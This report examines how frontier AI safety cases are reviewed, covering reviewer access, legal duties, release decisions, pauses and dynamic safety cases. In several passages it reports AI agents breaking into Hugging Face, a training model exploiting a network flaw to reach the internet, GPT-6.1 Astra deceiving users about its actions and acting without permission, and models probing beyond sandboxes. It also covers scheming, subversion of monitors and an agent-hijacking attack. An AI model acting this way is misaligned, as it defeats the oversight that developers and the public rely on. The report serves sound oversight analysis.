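| Verdict | Case does not justify its conclusion | Agrees that risk is very low | Agrees, but uncertain about one main claim | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |
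| Effect | No reported effect on the release | Company revised its report on models already in use | Company revised its report on a model already in use | METR expected a revised report on models already in use |

The reviewers in the table asked different questions. METR mainly asked whether the risk was low, and could use what it knew from other sources. Barrett and colleagues asked whether the document proved its conclusion. They treat a case as incomplete if it has even one open defeater, and Anthropic's reports would also fail by that standard.

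Access helped METR most by giving it facts that Anthropic had not published. The clearest example is the company's correction about training pressure, which no reader could have found in the report. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment, on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological flaws and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

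In the Opus 4.6 review, METR withdrew three issues entirely after Anthropic privately gave explanations that were not in its report. A reviewer with only the published text would have listed all three as open. METR also had access to the redacted passages and confirmed that they had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic promised some external reviewers the same access to its later report on Claude Mythos Preview.

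Anyone could find other problems in public documents. METR learned from a system card about the employees who had changed their survey answers, and Barrett and colleagues found the near-identical awareness tests in a paper. In the running example, a careful reader could notice that the company never considered whether persistent attackers are more skilled. But the reader could neither learn that some of the company's testers own shares nor check that the safeguards were on for every user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a real example of why that check matters. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had run contractors' conversations without its biological weapons filters over eleven months.

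Even METR had to trust Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than its predecessor, because it could not verify them. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) marks where confidential evidence informed its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review, a power METR wants to limit to redactions in future.

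## Choosing a reviewer: access, independence and legal duties

METR found the error in Anthropic's account of its training because Anthropic had agreed to answer METR's questions. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that wants an outside review has to agree on terms like these with the reviewer. The reviewer it chooses and the access it grants determine which claims in the safety case an outsider can check.

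### Who could do the review

Government institutes can examine some claims that private reviewers cannot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a private evaluator would have to accept part of any argument about nuclear risk without checking it. The Frontier Model Forum also considers outside assessment especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

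These institutes also employ skilled attackers. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, so the company could presumably end them.

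Non-profit evaluators such as METR have no shareholders, and several publish their reports in full, but they still depend on the developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR takes no other payment from the companies or their employees, but it shares a research centre with some of their staff. Some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

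A large commercial firm can supply many people used to checking records and procedures, but it may also have other business with the developer. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

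Academics usually have less to lose from writing an unfavourable report. University researchers helped review Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, and the review found serious gaps using little more than published documents. But academics without special access can't check whether a company's account of how it trained its models is true.

A developer has few candidates, whichever type of reviewer it prefers. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who helped review Google DeepMind's case, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with such a connection might leave nobody competent to do the work, so disclosure and limits on the closest ties seem more realistic.

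### What each claim requires a reviewer to see

In the running example, the company claims that its safeguards at most double the average attacker's chance of success. A reviewer needs different kinds of access to check the claims that support this one, and to check two other claims that a company might make.

| Claim | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the stated evidence | The full safety case and the sources it cites |
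| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals, the tools an attacker would have, permission to fine-tune, and transcripts of the developer's own tests |
| The safeguards deter at least 89 of 100 attackers | The released system with every safeguard on, realistic accounts, and records of bans |
| Training gave the model no reason to deceive | Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training data, reward records and the model's raw reasoning |
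| Staff keep the safeguards running | Monitoring records, a log of changed settings, and interviews with the staff responsible |
| Nobody steals the weights | Security records and permission to attempt a break-in |
| The company followed its framework | Records of decisions, internal messages, and interviews with people who disagreed |

A reviewer who sees only the first row's material can still reject the case by finding one bad inference, but accepting it requires someone to check every claim it relies on. METR's proposal, published in October, goes beyond documents and test accounts. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions has, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

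Access also has to last long enough to be useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed to five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before the model's release but got four, NPR reports. It had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Testers who report no serious problems after four days may have run out of time to find them.

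A reviewer given more access may not have time to read everything. According to Mother Jones, the researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and too much material to read themselves. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. The developer in the example should therefore consider how many people the reviewer can send, as well as how many records it can give the reviewer.

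### Embedded or outside, paid or unpaid

Embedded reviewers can follow up on things nobody thought to write down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. In the running example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the support team had loosened a classifier, which no test of the model's abilities would reveal.

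Reviewers who stay outside the developer can often speak more freely. Under the terms OpenAI offered in 2025, evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish without OpenAI's approval. Evaluators who tested the model before release signed confidentiality agreements and had to let OpenAI review and possibly redact their reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer could reasonably use both kinds of reviewer, because outsiders can repeat some of the embedded team's tests once the model is public and report any disagreement.

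A developer can put pressure on a reviewer whether or not it pays them. It can drop a paid reviewer after a harsh report, and it can refuse an unpaid one access to its next model. Somebody also has to cover the cost of the review. A regulator or a common fund could pay reviewers and assign them to companies, which would weaken both kinds of pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies now "have all the bargaining power", and thinks that changing this requires legal mandates.

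### From September's pledges to November's agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow. Both companies described the access as "employee-like". Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture within days. OpenAI first published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

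OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on those organisations' announcements and on extracts from OpenAI's post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see |
|---|---|---|
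| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behavior, approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and correct it | Internal models and systems, in unspecified depth |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, the model's runs and monitoring records from that training |
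| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documentation |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed plan, in which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims OpenAI makes about subversion, meaning a model undermining the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

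The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose a model has attempted subversion three times. If monitoring catches each attempt with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, it would miss all three only once in a thousand cases. If it catches each with 20 percent probability, it would miss all three about half the time, and a clean record would be very weak evidence that the model had not attempted subversion. Apollo should therefore establish how reliable the detection is before anyone relies on the record.

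METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. A second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Goodfire's work is the least like a review. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that helps build a safeguard is still badly placed to judge whether it is good enough.

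### Parts of the evidence, and no whole case

None of the four agreements, as announced, covers a whole safety case. OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases" and limits the first round to alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Transluce comes closest, because it will see safety case documentation, but its task is to judge the alignment tests. It also has only six weeks, from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

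This leaves the links between the parts unexamined. In the running example, one assessor could correctly confirm the testers' times and another the ban records, but both might miss that attackers who persist may be more skilled than those who give up, because that issue arises only in the calculation that combines their results. A developer that divides the work among specialists should also give one reviewer the whole argument and the authority to question any step. The announced assessments would not help much in this case, since it concerns members of the public misusing a released model.

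Under the agreements, the four evaluators also won't test whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Mowshowitz objects to this because he considers such testing the primary function of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the agreements as credible first steps that OpenAI took voluntarily.

### The dispute over access

Most of the criticism concerned the gap between the September pledge and the November terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

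OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally.

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some research teams. This is the weaker complaint, since a company has good reason to vet anyone who will handle unreleased models, and Transluce says the screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Control over interviews is harder to defend, because the staff a company would rather keep away from assessors may be the ones who know what went wrong.

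Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The terms still leave a large gap, because Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will likewise list which access requests OpenAI approved and declined.

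But Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A public report could therefore be favourable about released models but leave out a more capable one that the company already uses. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access.

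### The October dismissals

The argument about access had become more bitter after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), another NPR story, reports that they accuse OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

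Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

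OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It signed them the following month, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR did not fully come true. But he thinks the narrower terms show that OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

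OpenAI has not published evidence of the breach, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal, an employee who has watched a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR may tell the next assessor as little as possible. Before a review starts, a company can reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. The assessors also need a way to hear from employees without the company knowing who spoke.

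### What the law requires

No law required either company to make these arrangements. Existing and forthcoming rules differ in whether they call for testing a particular system or a company's adherence to its own framework.

| Measure | Role of outside reviewers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories agree to independent evaluation, with exceptions | Both: outsiders evaluate the model, and the company assesses its own adherence |
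| California's SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used them | Both, through reports on each model and penalties for breaking the framework |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set rules for assessors and auditors | Neither directly |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Mainly adherence |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No general duty to hire an auditor | Both, mostly through the developer's own disclosures |
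| White House Accord | Companies promise to use one, but nobody can enforce it | Mainly the company's safety practices |

The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends regulators a report on each model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy the code, commits the company to documenting this justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The code excuses a company from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looks for but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are only a few dozen organisations in the field.

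California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but not to let an outsider check that they do. The law can also cover smaller disasters than a company's own framework does. OpenAI's governance framework, written to comply with SB 53, counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The top-level claim in the running example instead uses the 1,000-death threshold from OpenAI's main framework. An attack that killed 200 people would be consistent with that claim but well above the governance framework's threshold. A reviewer should therefore ask which threshold the safety case uses before treating it as evidence of legal compliance.

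California's newer bills concern the reviewers. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Both had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor when Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Lehane would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally.

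Illinois' audits will be harder for a company to avoid, but a yearly audit is poorly timed for judging individual releases because a developer may release several models between audits.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, has no such timetable. The signatories promised to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. OpenAI says its November agreements support that promise, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But he also says that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its safety commitments, so an agreement can apparently satisfy the accord without any such check.

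A lawsuit can sometimes force a company to hand over evidence that assessors cannot obtain, such as internal messages, but usually only after the harm that a safety case is supposed to prevent. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

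## Deciding on a reviewed case and keeping it valid

In the running example, the decision-maker now has the company's safeguard case and the red team's report, which includes the jailbreak and the doubt about persistent attackers' skill. The decision-maker can accept the case, accept it for a narrower release, send it back or stop the release.

### Accept, narrow, return or stop

Whoever accepts the safety case also accepts its residual risk, and should be named as having done so. Nobody could reasonably accept this case as it stands, because the jailbreak disproves the claim that the model at most doubles the average attacker's chance of success.

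The company might propose a narrower release instead. Suppose the jailbreak works only when an attacker spreads requests over many conversations that share a memory. If the company leaves out the memory feature, its safeguards again deter 90 of 100 attackers. But the attackers who persist may still be more skilled than average. If each is three times as likely to succeed as the average attacker, the model adds 0.027 expected successes a year for each of them. The claim allows only 0.1 in total, so the safeguards would have to deter 97 of the 100.

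With that figure, the decision-maker can make a specific request when returning the case. The company can either show that persistent attackers are no more skilled than the rest, or strengthen its safeguards until they deter 97. If the decision-maker asked only for more testing, the company could choose tests it expects to pass.

A narrower release also denies honest users some useful capabilities. Axios reported that when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber tools, it acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

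If no change would make the claim true, the decision-maker can stop the release. Employees may still keep using the model or train its successor from it. Buhl and colleagues therefore intend safety cases to support decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and they count fine-tuning and applying safeguards as development.

### Who decides, and whether a rejection binds anyone

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. It then assesses the residual risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release until the model meets its safety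 criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares these arrangements with those at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, one or more of its internal councils must approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

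None of these arrangements gives an outside reviewer a veto. OpenAI's leadership can overrule even its own advisory group, so a red team's rejection has an effect only if someone with authority acts on it.

A government's objection can have more force. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an opinion piece from June 2026, describes how the US administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. According to the piece, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A developer can't write a safety case against unstated criteria, and these companies had their releases restricted without being told what evidence would change the decision.

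### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

A rejection is harder for a company to respect if the problem takes a year to fix rather than a week, because rivals may release several models in the meantime. METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that early frameworks dealt with this by setting conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's protections were insufficient.

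In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that one company cannot control the combined risk from all developers by pausing on its own.

Whether stopping alone helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 percent. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 4 percent. But if the developer that stopped loses customers and staff to a careless rival, and this raises the rival's contribution from 1 point to 2.5, the total rises to 5.5 percent. Anthropic's reasoning holds only in the second case, and nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. A pause might also encourage rivals to slow down.

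The change also makes Anthropic's safety arguments a weaker restraint on the company. Under the old promise, Anthropic had committed in advance to what it would do if an argument was inadequate. Now it can find its argument inadequate and still decide that continuing is better for the world, a decision in which it has a large financial interest.

Anthropic still slows down at times. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of new frontier models (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company only sometimes does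 the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It checked each workload separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

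Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. This resembles returning a safety case, since the work resumes when the evidence is good enough. But OpenAI both set the requirements and judged when it had met them, and the pause began because of an incident rather than a reviewer's objection to a written argument.

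According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said at the time that its own guardrails prevented misbehavior that might call for such a pause. Anthropic's customers and rivals had no easy way to check this.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

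OpenAI wants common standards partly so that a company that takes such precautions doesn't lose ground to its rivals.

### Greenblatt's doubts about high-assurance cases

A two-week pause may be enough to fix a network, but some safety cases would require solving problems that have been open for years. Ryan Greenblatt's *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts. A high-assurance case for such a system would have to show, in a form that others can audit, that the existential risk is very small. Greenblatt expects companies to fail at this if progress is fast.

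The first obstacle Greenblatt describes is that the developer would have to secure the model's weights against operations that the most capable states treat as a priority. He thinks no AI company is likely to manage this within four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity.

The other obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt expects known methods to produce too little evidence to rule it out, and doubts that other strategies would reduce the risk enough in a short time. He focuses most of his argument on scheming because he thinks other forms of misalignment, though they also matter, are probably much easier to address. As Pistillo reported, he also thinks that companies are unlikely to pause when they cannot make the case.

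OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against that last prediction. The company stopped valuable work twice in three months, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, while the obstacles Greenblatt describes could take years to overcome. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for the August pause but does not consider it a commitment to an extended halt. He adds that a company willing to make small sacrifices has at least taken the first step towards making large ones.

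Another reply is that less demanding cases could still improve what companies do. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Greenblatt, who grants that they would have some effect but expects it to be small, especially at less responsible companies. In the same collection, Lucas Texeira and colleagues are more hopeful. They think safety cases could serve as "boundary objects", shared documents that help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together.

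These replies support writing cases for current models, where a developer can often fix a failed argument in weeks, but they don't refute most of Greenblatt's argument about the systems he has in mind. For a more capable system, it would be risky to rely on the developer to produce an adequate case in time, or to stop if it could not.

### A safety case for a training run

On 29 September, OpenAI published initial guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was building towards. It doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

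OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training would have several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, each with a veto. OpenAI names the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give the people who want the run to go ahead a personal reason to care about the safety case, but it might also give them a reason to describe an incident as minor.

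Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the other operational rules. Staff record dissents through pre-mortems, exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The case has to cover the residual risks completely, and the developer must be able to pause a run and roll the model back. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold every veto. He would also count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He calls the full version a good aspirational list, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

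Unlike a case for a release, a case for a training run covers a system that doesn't exist yet and keeps changing while the case applies. The developer can't test the finished model, so it has to argue from earlier runs, smaller runs and tests of checkpoints during training. The main danger comes from the model's own actions, since the public isn't using it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches a Critical threshold needs sufficient safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

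A training run also gives a model many chances to misbehave. Suppose a smaller run of 300,000 episodes contains no escape attempts. The upper bound on the rate of attempts is about 3 divided by the number of episodes, so the true rate could still be one in 100,000. At that rate, a full run of ten million episodes would contain about 100 attempts. If the sandbox stops each attempt with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If the company reliably stops the run after the first attempt, the chance is 1 percent. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the rule for pausing the run and on whether the pause works.

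In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected a model's contact with an outside chatbot and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after confusion over whether it should have stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The guidelines published nine days after the incident recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped this run, because the reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

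OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI can therefore enforce approval in practice, which a policy document alone would not allow. But the outside review of one Google DeepMind case took four person-months, so OpenAI's research cases are presumably much shorter or cover many jobs at once.

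Control Room also doesn't speed up the decision. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert should follow within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. With the 35 seconds added, a model could continue the activity for about an hour.

### Staged reviews

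In the staged reviews that OpenAI described in November, the safety argument changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment and relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. When employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages and code. The sandbox then no longer provides most of the protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls on the wider system.

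A developer therefore cannot simply apply a research case to internal use. The claim that a model cannot reach the internet may be well supported during training but false once employees start using the model. The company also has some discretion over who checks each move, because under the November account the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's committee.

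### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

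On this account, the evidence came from alignment tests. Nobody has reported that a reviewer rejected a safety case for the model, and the September guidelines did not cover releases. OpenAI mentions both safety cases and the decision to hold the model back in its November post, but does not say that one led to the other.

Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. That explanation is also plausible, since customers have little use for an assistant that lies about what it did. Because the tests and ordinary product judgement supported the same decision, the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that customers loved but whose safety case had failed.

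Another problem was that Jain compared the new model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which can only detect a decline. If GPT-6 Astra had been just as deceptive, Jain would have found no regression. A safety case might have helped, because its writer would have had to state how much deception is acceptable and why, regardless of how the previous model behaved.

OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning. The next model would need new evidence, because further training could remove the deception or just make it harder to detect.

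### When an accepted case expires

Suppose the company in the running example fixes the jailbreak, shows that persistent attackers are no more skilled than others, and gets its case accepted with 90 of 100 attackers deterred. The claim covers twelve months, but events can make it false much sooner. The company should decide in advance what it will check for each kind of event.

| Event | What the company checks |
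|---|---|
| Model update | Whether the capability and jailbreak tests still describe the new version |
| New tool | Whether an attacker now needs less time, skill or help |
| Wider access | Whether the new users differ from those the case assumed, and whether account checks cover them |
| Incident | Which claims the incident contradicts, including in the cases for other models |
| Result near the limit | How small a change would make the claim false |

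Rules for some of these events already exist. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The six-month check is a useful backstop, but the other triggers matter more for a company that updates its model every few weeks.

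An update can make an unwritten assumption false. OpenAI found that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. A newer model, built to work towards a goal for a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A safety case that relied on models stopping at those limits would have failed for the newer model, even if the sandbox hadn't changed.

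Incidents need more interpretation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone, which invalidates any safety case for a research environment that relies only on sandboxing. But based on later tests, it also believed that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, the case for a public release could remain valid even though the incident invalidated the case for internal research. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, so a reviewer should ask to see the tests.

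### Dynamic safety cases

Somebody has to notice when one of these events happens. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced dynamic safety cases so that engineers could maintain assurance throughout a system's life, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Engineers keep collecting evidence while the system is in use, add the new evidence to the case and update the argument when necessary. In 2024, Carlan and colleagues proposed applying the idea to frontier AI.

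The method depends on connecting claims to measurements. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a system may be violating a claim in its safety case. For each indicator, the developer sets a value at which it must re-examine the claim.

In the running example, an attacker's 300 requests take 90 days with the safeguards in place. The company then gives the model an agent feature that does the work of three requests in one. The classifiers stay the same, and the model still refuses as large a share of harmful requests.

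The attacker now needs only 100 requests, which would take 10 days without safeguards. If the delay shrinks in proportion, the safeguards add 20 days instead of 60, for a total of 30 days. Half of all attackers would persist that long, so the safeguards deter 50 people instead of 90. The average attacker's chance of success rises from 1.9 to 5.5 times the baseline, and the top-level claim is false.

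An indicator based on refusal rates would have missed this. A better one would be the number of requests testers need to finish a fixed set of harmless stand-in tasks. The company can set the threshold using its earlier estimates that 40 of 100 attackers would persist for 40 days and 10 for 90 days. If the number of persistent attackers falls evenly between those points, the claim fails once the total time drops below about 88 days, which corresponds to 294 requests. A 2 percent improvement in the model's efficiency would reach that point, so almost any update would require a new evaluation. The company would do better to build more margin into its safeguards before release.

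Dynamic cases can track only what someone has thought to measure. In 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* found no published pattern for building such indicators into a safety argument, so developers had little to copy. An indicator may also reveal a problem too late if the company measures it only after an update is live. With the agent feature, an attacker needs 30 days, so the one-month response that Clymer and colleagues suggest would give the fastest attackers time to finish. The company therefore has to run this test before it releases the update.
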